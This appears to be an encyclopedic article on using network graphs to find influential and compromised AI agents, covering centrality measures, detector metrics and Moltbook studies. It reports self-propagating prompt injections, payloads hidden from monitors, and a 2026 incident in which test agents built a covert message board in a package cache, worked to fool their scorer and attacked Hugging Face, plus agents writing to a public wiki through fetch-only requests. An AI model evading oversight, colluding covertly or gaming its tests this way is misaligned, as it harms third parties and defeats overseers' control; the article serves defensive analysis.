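# Graph analysis of agent interaction networks: finding influential and compromised AI agents

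## Agents, messages and the two things the analysis looks for

Graph analysis of agent interaction networks studies groups of AI agents using records of which agent sends messages to which. An agent here is a program built on a large language model that reads inputs, takes actions such as searching the web or running code, and can send messages to other agents. The analysis aims to find the agents that drive what the group does and any agent that an attacker has taken over. Most of its methods predate these agents and come from the study of social networks, epidemiology, and the search for fake accounts and botnets (groups of hijacked computers under one attacker's control).

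Some of these groups are already large. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues list populations ranging from dozens of agents in a continuously running simulated world to hundreds of thousands on Moltbook, a social platform for agents only. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, in the episode that ended in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

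Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, called for monitoring whole networks as well as individual systems, because a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to harm globally. They wanted to know how often AI systems interact with one another and with people, whether clusters of agents form, and how central AI nodes become. Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents and similarly concluded that judging the safety of such a population "requires mapping who interacts with whom".

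### How one agent's output becomes another's input

*SoK* (2026), by Yang, Xu and colleagues, reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. It defines such a system as one with at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another. The number of language models does not matter. Two agents may run on the same model, and an agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work in successive steps still counts as one agent. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) gives the examples of MetaGPT and ChatDev, which assign separate agents to different stages of software development.

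A simple case is the test application that Lee and Tiwari (2024) built for *Prompt Infection*. One agent reads an outside document, and a strategist, a summarizer, an editor and a writer then refine the result in turn. Each agent's output enters the next agent's context, which is the text a model reads when it produces output. Lee and Tiwari ran the application with global messaging, where every agent sees the complete message history, and with local messaging, where each agent sees only part of the history from its predecessors.

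Messages are one of several ways an agent can influence another. An agent can also write to a shared memory or file that another agent opens later. Yang and colleagues point out that this lets its influence return after the original exchange is over. An agent can also delegate a task, along with some authority to use a tool or a password.

Later agents may correct a mistake they receive, accept it or amplify it. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, answering the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Those models are old and the exact figures would differ today, but the experiment shows that passing text along can change its content even without an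 attack.

### How an injected instruction travels

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions its operator did not give. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who plants a prompt in a website that the AI then visits for a user. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and has to tell them apart.

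Models have become much better at this. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which arrives through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). So roughly 3 in 100 indirect attempts still get through. If attempts were independent, an agent that met 50 of them would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9713⁵⁰) of falling for at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and a test set may be harder than ordinary web pages, so this only roughly illustrates why a small failure rate matters for an agent that reads all day. OpenAI does not expect the problem to go away, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

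A prompt injection that succeeds against one agent in a group can spread to others. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI published in September 2026. An agent is assigned to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to append the full original message to the reply. The agent does so, and the reply carries the instruction to the recipient. If the recipient also has an agent that reads their mail, that agent may do the same. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its examples show one agent reproducing the text rather than a chain of agents passing it on.

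A prompt injection that makes an agent pass it on in this way is called an infectious prompt. Lee and Tiwari sent one down a chain of agents in 2024, and *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that such text can persist through files that agents write for themselves. An outsider can therefore take control of an agent that has no access to the outside world by going through another agent that does. Which agents an attacker can reach depends on which agents are in contact with each other.

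Yang and colleagues warn against assuming that every injection in a multi-agent system is a network problem. As a test, they propose removing the link between the agents and checking whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. If it persists unchanged, the same attack would have worked on a single agent.

### The group as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In an interaction network, the nodes are agents, and an edge from one agent to another means that the first sent messages to the second. The edges are directed because A may write to B without B writing back. An edge is weighted if it has a number attached, such as the number of messages sent. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a hub is a node with far more edges than most others.

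The analysis uses message metadata (sender, recipient, time, frequency and size), not message text. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) defines the communication graph of agents the same way, attaching timing, frequency and volume to each edge.

A small network will serve for worked examples from here on. It has seven agents. A, B and C all have links to one another, and so do E, F and G. D has links only to C and E. Every link works in both directions. The adjacency matrix of this network is a square table with a row and a column for each agent, and it holds a 1 wherever the row's agent sends messages to the column's agent:

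| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **G** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums to that agent's degree, which is 3 for C and E and 2 for every other agent. A weighted version replaces the 1s with message counts. If C sent D 40 messages and D sent back 5, the entry in row C, column D would be 40 and the entry in row D, column C would be 5. Multiplying the unweighted matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of agents. The product has a 1 in row A, column D, because there is one two-step route from A to D, through C. An infectious prompt that reaches A needs at least four steps to get to G, and C, D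 and E must each pass it on.

A network's topology is its pattern of links. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of steps between them. Studies of multi-agent systems often use a few standard topologies, compared below with seven agents each.

| Topology | Pattern | Links | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent passes to the next | 6 | 6 |
| Star | one centre, six agents around it | 6 | 2 |
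| Tree | one root, two agents under it, two under each of those | 6 | 4 |
| Ring | a chain with its ends joined | 7 | 3 |
| Complete | every agent has a link to every other | 21 | 1 |
| Seven-agent example | two triangles joined through D | 8 | 4 |

The chain, the star and the tree have the same number of links but very different distances between agents. In the star, every message between two outer agents passes through the centre, while in the complete graph all agents can message each other directly.

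### Influential agents and compromised agents

An agent is influential if a change in its behaviour would change what the group does. Influence is therefore causal, and it depends on how the agent and its neighbours behave as well as on the agent's position in the network. Suppose C, in the seven-agent example, sends D a summary every hour. A change in C can reach E, F and G if D bases its own messages on those summaries, but not if D ignores them and writes to E about something else. The record of who wrote to whom, and how often, may be identical in both cases.

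The direct way to test this is to intervene. Passaro and colleagues replaced part of a simulated population with agents that always pushed one convention. They placed these agents at the hubs, at the least connected nodes or at random, and measured how many it took in each case to get the other agents to switch to that convention. It took the fewest at the hubs. This result is intuitive, but intuition about networks is sometimes wrong. Hammond and colleagues note that the power lines whose failure is most likely to bring down a grid need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded.

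A compromised agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions, whether the attacker reached it directly or through another agent. Compromise cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence that infers it from content, has a language model examine a suspect agent's response, incoming messages, memory and tool outputs, and compare the memory with the original task to find anything that does not belong. Someone who has only metadata must rely on changes in the timing, volume or recipients of messages, and sometimes compromise changes these very little. For example, OpenAI's email agent was going to reply anyway, so the infected reply has the same sender and recipient as a healthy one. It is longer, but so is any reply that quotes the message it answers.

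An agent can be influential or compromised without being both. The agent at the centre of a star writes to everyone because its designers gave it that job, and it may not be compromised at all. In Lee and Tiwari's application, the attack first hits the document reader, which is at the end of the chain and has only one link. It is exposed because it has permission to open outside files, and the message graph doesn't record permissions. A high score for centrality (a measure of a node's position in the network) is therefore not evidence of compromise, though it may indicate how much damage a compromise would do.

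### How to score a detector

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 agents are compromised and a detector flags 67 agents, of which 18 are compromised and 49 are healthy. Its detection rate is the share of compromised agents that it flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of healthy agents that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged agents that are compromised, 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flagged agents are therefore healthy, even though the detector flags only 5% of healthy agents.

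Precision depends on how common compromise is. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were compromised, a detector with the same detection rate and false positive rate would flag 180 of them and 40 healthy ones, for a precision of 82%. Testing a detector on a group where one agent in five is compromised therefore overstates its precision in a group where one in fifty is. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a worse guide, because when one agent in fifty is compromised, the first detector scores 94.9% and a detector that never flags any agent scores 98%.

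Many detectors give each agent a suspicion score and leave the cut-off to the user. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises such scores over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With two compromised agents at 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the compromised agent scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not account for how rare compromise is, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision. A defender with time to inspect only ten agents cares mainly about the ten at the top of the list. Dangol makes the equivalent point about an attacker who picks workflows to interfere with, whose gain depends on precision among the top-ranked cases rather than overall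 accuracy.

Attack success rate is the share of agents or tasks that end in the outcome the attacker wanted. If 30 of 120 tasks end with the user receiving a malicious link, the rate is 25%. It doesn't measure how well a detector works, because a defence can lower it without identifying any compromised agents. For example, The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that in work by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, a one-paragraph warning to the agents cut the spread of self-propagating text to near zero.

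### Why leave the messages unread

Graph analysis ignores the text of messages, even though the proof of compromise is there, often because the analyst can't read it. End-to-end encryption hides what agents write, but a message still needs an address, so whoever carries the traffic sees who contacts whom, when, how often and how much. Dangol looked up 1,424 agent endpoints in the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that Cloudflare stood in front of 42% of them and three companies in front of 75%. Such a company sees the traffic that arrives at those endpoints, which is a large part of the graph but not all of it.

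Agents handle people's mail, contracts and payments, and Yang and colleagues observe that a monitor with a wider view detects more but also concentrates sensitive material and control in one place. Metadata reveals less than text but still a good deal, so privacy is a weaker reason to rely on it than it first appears. In Dangol's example, an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service and then uses payment settlement and contract review is probably arranging a cross-border deal. On real traffic between agents, Dangol's classifier identified the type of task from metadata alone six times as often as chance would.

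Having a language model read agents' full activity logs is also expensive. When OpenAI began to publish reports on its agents' misbehaviour in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had to establish the facts from petabytes of activity logs, according to *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026). A petabyte is a million gigabytes. By contrast, the sender, recipient, time and size take up a few dozen bytes per message.

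Reading the messages may also fail, because attackers write them to get past whoever is reading. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two compromised agents that exchange a message which follows the protocol and looks benign to the monitors, which cannot recover the payload hidden in it. If a monitor is itself a language model, the attacker's text may also contain instructions for it. However carefully the messages are worded, the graph still shows when an agent suddenly starts writing to forty agents it has never contacted. It provides much less evidence when the attacker keeps to the agent's usual correspondents, as in the email injection.

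## How message records become a graph, and what they leave out

To measure an agent's position in a network, an analyst first has to turn a log of events into nodes and edges. There is rarely only one way to do this, so the analyst decides what counts as a node or an edge, which way each edge points, how much weight it has and what period the graph covers. These decisions can change which agent looks important.

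### What counts as a node

A node can stand for a run, an account, a model or an owner. A run is one session of an agent, from start to stop. Runs are the natural choice of node when looking for compromised agents, because an injected instruction is usually in the context of a particular run. But using runs can split one agent into two nodes, for example when a new run loads an old run's saved notes, along with anything malicious in them.

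Many logs record only accounts, and one account can cover many runs. One owner can also have many agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, or one for every 88 agents. One person may therefore control all the agents in a cluster of 50 that reply to one another. A graph with one node per model is smaller still. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident, described below, ran on one of two models, so such a graph would reduce them to two nodes and could not show which agents coordinated others.

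### One log, two graphs

Suppose five agents, P, Q, R, S and T, produce this log in a day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | P sends Q a message |
| 09:02 | Q replies to P |
| 09:10 | P sends Q a message |
| 09:15 | P sends Q a message |
| 09:30 | Q sends R a message |
| 09:40 | Q saves a file, plan.txt |
| 10:00 | S opens plan.txt |
| 10:05 | T opens plan.txt |
| 14:00 | S sends P a message |

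One analyst counts only messages and weights each edge by their number. Another draws an unweighted edge from one agent to another whenever text passed between them, whether by message or by file. Their graphs rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Messages only: total outgoing weight | Messages and files: number of outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 |
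| T | 0 | 0 |

In the message graph, P is the most active agent and T has no edges. When the graph also includes files, Q reaches every other agent and P reaches only Q. Both graphs describe the log correctly. The message graph would be enough to answer a question about workload, but a study of infectious prompts needs the files, because a malicious instruction in plan.txt would reach S and T without anyone sending them a message.

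A stricter analyst might require a reply before drawing an edge, which would leave only the link between P and Q. Requiring replies is sensible on a social platform such as Moltbook, where many posts get no response, but it would delete every edge in a one-way chain like Lee and Tiwari's.

In a graph used to study spread, each edge should point in the direction the text moves. When S opens plan.txt, S takes the action, but the text moves from Q to S, so the edge should point from Q to S.

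The time window matters because a graph of the whole day includes routes that no text could have taken. Text can travel along a route only if the steps happen in order. The message graph has a route from S to P to Q to R, but S wrote to P at 14:00, hours after P's last message to Q, so nothing S wrote that day could have reached R that way. Shorter windows remove some of these impossible routes but also cut real ones. With a separate graph for each hour, Q saves the file in one graph and S and T open it in the next, so neither graph contains the whole route.

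### Shared files and message boards

Q never wrote to S or T, so it is linked to them only through plan.txt. A two-mode graph represents such links directly. Its nodes are agents and documents, and every edge joins an agent to a document. Most measures of position assume a graph of agents alone, so analysts usually convert the two-mode graph into an agent-only graph, a step called projection.

The simplest projection links any two agents that used the same document. For plan.txt it gives Q–S, Q–T and S–T. The S–T link is false because both agents only read the file, so neither could have used it to pass anything to the other. False links multiply quickly, because a document with *n* users produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. If 100 agents open a setup guide that their operator wrote, the projection gains 4,950 links, none of which reflects contact between agents.

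Recording writes and reads separately fixes much of this. Let W be a table with a row for each agent, a column for each document, and a 1 wherever the agent wrote to the document. Let R be the same table for reads. Multiplying W by the transpose of R (R with its rows and columns swapped) gives a table with a row and a column for each agent. Each entry is the number of documents that the row's agent wrote to and the column's agent read. For the log above, the only nonzero entries are in row Q, at columns S and T. The setup guide adds nothing because no agent wrote to it. The analyst should still check times, since an agent that opened a file before an edit didn't receive the edit.

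Message boards remain a problem because they have many writers as well as many readers. If 1,200 agents all post on and read a board that the analyst treats as one document, the projection has an edge in both directions between every pair, about 1.4 million in all, and every agent has the same position in the graph. Treating each post as its own document avoids this but requires a record of who read which post. A compromise is to give each document a fixed total weight and divide it among the pairs it links, so that each link from a document with many users counts for little. This reduces noise, but it also plays down a malicious post that everyone reads, which a defender would most want to see.

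### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of agents communicating through shared storage is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing much of it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

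OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the approved interaction network had no edges. But they could all install software through Artifactory, a package repository that does not keep its users' activity separate. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create directories in the repository's cache, and it put a request for help in a directory's name. Other agents saw the request and answered in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

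By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board. They spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool the test's scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

A graph built only from the approved channels would have been empty. A graph of connections to the repository, Artifactory, would have been a star with Artifactory at the centre, which is also what ordinary package installation looks like. Traffic volume was more revealing. On July 4, agents using an earlier message board put so much load on Artifactory that it went down, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which wiped that board. Two days later,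 new agents were communicating through the replacement.

The raw records also show how much the graph depends on the choice of edge weight. The main board held about 1.2 million entries. Wijk and colleagues identified 87% of these as fragments of 5,855 files, which agents had to split up to post, at an average of about 180 entries per file. If each entry added 1 to an edge's weight, an agent that shared one file of that size would outweigh an agent that gave orders to a hundred others.

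### Who coordinated the agents

Wijk and colleagues looked at assignments, meaning messages in which one agent gave another work. One agent had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and about ten hours after the board began, the founder passed its research on to this agent. The agent then acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board during the periods when it was active.

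The agent's recipients often delegated further, so its own share of assignments understates its reach. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% is a lot for one agent among 1,200.

The coordinator sent close to 20% of assignments on July 9 but about 5% by July 11, as it became less active and other large coordinators took on more around the attack. One of them, the first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, then assigned other agents to different parts of the intrusion. The earlier coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack but was not one of its main organisers. An analyst who pooled the whole week's assignments into one graph could easily mistake the earlier coordinator for the leader of the attack.

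Counting assignments also misses agents that mattered because of a single message. On July 9 the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and posted about it, and some agents began looking for login credentials. Another agent found working ones the next day. Wijk and colleagues believe the founder started this search, but its post would be one entry among tens of thousands.

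The 11 agents that an AI classifier picked out as most important had all stopped by early July 12, and activity then dropped sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them, so the drop doesn't show whether the attack depended on its coordinators.

### Recovering the edges from the text

The sender and recipient names in this graph came from the text of the messages, not from metadata, and anyone could write any name. To find messages addressed to a particular agent, Wijk and colleagues searched the text for patterns such as a reply marker followed by "to" or "from". They found 24,778 and suspect that they missed many more because agents used many different formats.

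To check who wrote each message, the investigators compared the board with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. For 100 randomly chosen messages, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a probable author in six more. Before the investigators had the fuller set of transcripts, they had mistaken the coordinator's name for a phase of a project. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but they had signed only 429 by the end of that day. For nearly all the rest, identifying the author depends on a typed name and a match with a transcript.

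Readers were harder to identify than writers. Because the messages were directory names, an agent that listed the directory could receive thousands of them at once, and by the evening of July 9 the list was 14 megabytes long. Counting every listed message as read would link almost every agent to every other. So the investigators had a language model pick out from the transcripts the most important messages each agent read, counting only those the agent did something with. An edge in the resulting data therefore includes the model's judgement that the message had some effect, which no access log contains.

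On July 9 one agent made a directory to serve as its personal mailbox, and about five hours later another agent on the same board did the same. A projection could easily link the two. But the later agent treated the mailbox as a new idea in its reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues think it came up with the idea independently. About eight hours after that, yet another agent looked at a newly made mailbox and copied it. In both cases an agent made a mailbox after another had made one on the same board, and the agents' reasoning distinguishes the copying from the coincidence.

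### What the investigation could have missed

In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for their authors, they found only three in that set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. A graph built from the first set would have left out most of the agents that wrote about the attack. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set, selected by a search for the board's location, but it still lacks some of the agents' activity on the board because some transcripts break off early or have gaps.

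The records also leave out messages sent through other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, which is consistent with the investigators' understanding, though they did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. The missing share is probably small, but a few missing edges can matter a great deal if they are the only ones between two groups. In the seven-agent example, losing the link between C and D cuts A, B and C off from the rest, while losing the link between A and B still leaves a route between every pair of agents.

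The numbers may also contain errors. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and found that these analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The coordinator's percentages are rough because they come from comparing two different ways of classifying assignments. The order of some events is also uncertain, since the transcripts had no times for individual actions and Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. The median error in tests was 12 seconds, but with few known times to work from, an estimate could be hours off, enough to reverse the order of a post and an action that seems to follow from it.

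The investigation also covered only the period up to July 13, although entries on the board continued until July 19. It did not examine whether the agents used the board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

### The DSEWiki case

Agents can also find a shared document on the public internet, where nobody holds a full set of transcripts. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers during a web research task. The researchers behind the report, who included members of the nonprofit Nightingale Collective, think these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

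Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that OpenAI seems to have limited the agents, on most sites, to the type of web request that normally only fetches a page. DSEWiki's old software also accepts edits through this type of request, and the agents used it to post. An analyst who classed all such requests as reading would have missed that the agents were writing.

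The number of nodes in the graph is also unclear, because the agents chose their own names and one run could have used several. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names. According to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, about half of the names suggested a connection to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. A wiki's edit history lists who wrote on each page but not who read it, so on its own it supplies only the edges for writing in the two-mode graph.

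OpenAI has acknowledged the DSEWiki activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it lacks independent confirmation. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers can read what the agents posted but can't tell who was running them.

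## Measures of centrality and what they show on an agent social network

Once the message records form a graph, an analyst can give each agent a centrality score based on its position. Researchers devised the common scores for different purposes, such as ranking web pages or finding go-betweens in organisations, so the most central agent in a graph can depend on which score the analyst uses.

### What the measures calculate

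In the formulas below, *n* is the number of agents. A(i, j) is the entry in row i, column j of the adjacency matrix.

An agent's in-degree is the number of agents that write to it, and its out-degree is the number that it writes to:

in-degree(i) = Σⱼ A(j, i)

out-degree(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j)

Analysts often divide an agent's degree by *n* − 1, the largest possible value, to compare networks of different sizes. Degree counts only direct contacts and weights them equally. It is a reasonable measure of influence if text rarely travels beyond its first recipient.

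Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over all pairs of agents s and t other than v. The number of shortest routes between them is σ(s, t), and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. If a pair has two equally short routes and v is on one of them, v gets half a point. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives a score between 0 and 1. An agent with a high score has influence because it can block or alter what others send through it. The measure's weakness is that it counts only shortest routes, but agents don't plan routes, so text may well take a longer one.

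Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for contact with agents that are themselves central:

λ x(i) = Σⱼ A(j, i) x(j)

Here x(i) is the score of agent i, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. To compute the scores, a program can give every agent a score of 1, replace each score with the sum of the scores of the agents that write to it, rescale, and repeat until the relative scores stop changing. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) uses this measure to look for opinion leaders.

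PageRank, which Google's founders and their colleagues devised for web pages, is similar except that each agent divides its score among the agents it writes to:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/n + d Σⱼ PR(j) A(j, i) / out-degree(j)

The damping factor d is usually 0.85, which models a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random agent. An agent's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on that agent. PageRank divides an agent's score among the agents it links to, which suits attention, because attention is limited, better than it suits an infectious prompt, which an agent can send in full to forty others as easily as to one. Eigenvector centrality is closer to the infectious case because it passes the whole score to every recipient.

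Both measures depend on which way the edges point. On the web, a link points to the page that someone recommends, so a high PageRank marks a source. If edges instead run from the agent that writes a text to the agent that reads it, a high PageRank marks an agent that receives a lot of text. An analyst looking for sources in such a graph has to reverse the edges first. Reversing them also swaps in-degree and out-degree but leaves betweenness unchanged.

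The k-core is the largest group in which every agent has at least k links to others in the group. To find it, an analyst deletes every agent with fewer than k links and repeats this until every remaining agent has at least k. An agent whose 100 contacts have no other links is not even in the 2-core. The k-core identifies a closely connected group, in which each member can receive text from several others, but it does not rank the members.

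### Scores for the seven-agent example

In the seven-agent example, every link works in both directions, so in-degree and out-degree are equal. The eigenvector scores below are scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector | PageRank | Highest k-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, E** | 3 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.183 | 2 |
| **D** | 2 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.125 | 2 |
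| **A, B, F, G** | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.127 | 2 |

C and E lead on degree, eigenvector centrality and PageRank, but D leads on betweenness. The six agents other than D form 15 pairs. Nine of these pairs join one of A, B and C to one of E, F and G, and all their shortest routes go through D. Eight pairs have their shortest routes through C, since each of A and B must go through it to reach D, E, F or G.

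D has a higher eigenvector score than A, although both have two links, because both of D's contacts are well connected. After one round of summing, C and E have 3 and the other agents have 2. After the second, C has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, D has 3 + 3 = 6 and A has 2 + 3 = 5. The proportions eventually settle at the values in the table, with λ at about 2.34.

PageRank ranks D last, just behind A. D receives a third of C's score and a third of E's, while A receives a third of C's and half of B's. B has a lower score than E, but divides it between two agents instead of three. The k-core doesn't separate the agents. Every agent has at least two links, so all of them are in the 2-core. The 3-core is empty because deleting the five agents with two links leaves C and E with no links.

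Even in this small network, the agent that scores highest on one measure scores lowest on another. D matters most if a defender is worried about text crossing from one triangle to the other, while C and E matter most if the concern is how many agents a message reaches in one step.

### Graphs of Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents post in communities, comment on posts and reply to comments. Several teams downloaded its early activity and built graphs in which each edge runs from a commenting agent to the agent it responds to.

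Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, covered Moltbook's first three and a half days and 6,159 active agents. Each edge points from the replying agent to the agent whose post or comment it answered. The graph leaves out 178 agents that posted but never commented or got a reply. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, used the same kind of edge on a snapshot from February 4, limited to English-language posts. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, covered January 28 to February 8. They could collect only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, so all their edges point to post authors.

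| Study | Data up to | Agents in graph | Edges | Reciprocity | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | January 31 | 5,981 | 70,145 | 0.197 | −0.210 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | February 4 | 22,021 | 209,504 | 0.129 | −0.185 |
| Price and colleagues | February 8 | 14,067 | 109,032 | 0.010 | −0.094 |

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares data collected on February 2 with published figures for human networks. Its graph has 17,417 agents and 161,320 edges. Each edge points from an agent that commented to the agent whose comment it replied to or, if it commented directly on a post, to the agent that wrote the post.

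All of these graphs have heavy tails, meaning a few agents have far more links than a typical one. In the graph that Li, Ma and colleagues built, the median agent has 5 links and the average is 19, but one agent has 16,879. The average is a poor description of most agents in such a network, and a random sample will probably miss the hubs. Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Betweenness can be even more concentrated. In one graph in *MoltGraph* (2026), the top 1% of agents hold 46% of it.

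Reciprocity is the share of edges that have a matching edge in the other direction. Holtz's 0.197 means that in about one in five cases where one agent replied to another, the other also replied to it at some point. Holtz cites rates of 30% to 70% for some human networks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period on Moltbook, from January 27 to March 9, and reports a rate of 3.3%.

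These figures are all low, but the twentyfold gap between Holtz and Price and colleagues is probably due mostly to method. If Q comments on P's post and P answers underneath, Holtz's graph has an edge in each direction. The graph by Price and colleagues has only the edge from Q to P, because P's answer is a reply to a comment. Replies to comments are rare. Li, Ma and colleagues counted 19,580 of them, compared with 496,921 comments on posts. But their graph has only about 13,500 mutual pairs, so even so few replies could account for most of those pairs. Price and colleagues say that their reciprocity figures are lower bounds.

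Assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of the agents at either end of a link. It is positive if hubs mostly link to other hubs and negative if they mostly link to agents with few contacts. A star scores −1. The seven-agent example scores −0.6, because C and E, the two best-connected agents, have links only to agents with degree 2. Moltbook's values are closer to zero but negative in all three studies in the table, which fits a network of hubs surrounded by many agents with few contacts.

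Some of this is unavoidable, because there aren't enough hubs for an agent with thousands of links to be linked mainly to other hubs. Hou and Ji tested for this by shuffling the edges at random while keeping every agent's in-degree and out-degree the same. Moltbook's assortativity was still more negative than in the shuffled networks, and its agents' contacts were more often in contact with one another. The pattern therefore depends on which agents respond to which, as well as on how active or popular each one is.

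### Readers and authors

The edges in these studies run from commenter to author, which is easy to misread because text usually moves the other way. An agent that comments on a post has usually had the post in its context, but there is much less reason to think the author reads the comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads.

A high in-degree on Moltbook suggests that many agents read what the author wrote, so an attacker who controlled that agent could do a lot of damage with an infectious prompt. A high out-degree suggests that the agent read posts by many others, which makes it more likely to encounter a malicious one and become compromised.

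The agents that attract the most responses are mostly not the ones that respond the most. Price and colleagues used a method called HITS, which gives each agent one score for commenting on popular authors and another for attracting active commenters. No agent was in the top 20 on both scores. In the data of Li, Ma and colleagues, the agent SelfOrigin had the seventh-highest PageRank, with responses from 752 agents, but had responded to only two.

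Betweenness closely tracked how much an agent comments. Li, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between betweenness and out-degree, against 0.60 between betweenness and in-degree. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the agents identically.) An analyst who already has a list of the most prolific commenters would therefore learn little from calculating betweenness, which is much slower. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) also found active commenters to be important, since removing them quickly breaks the network into pieces.

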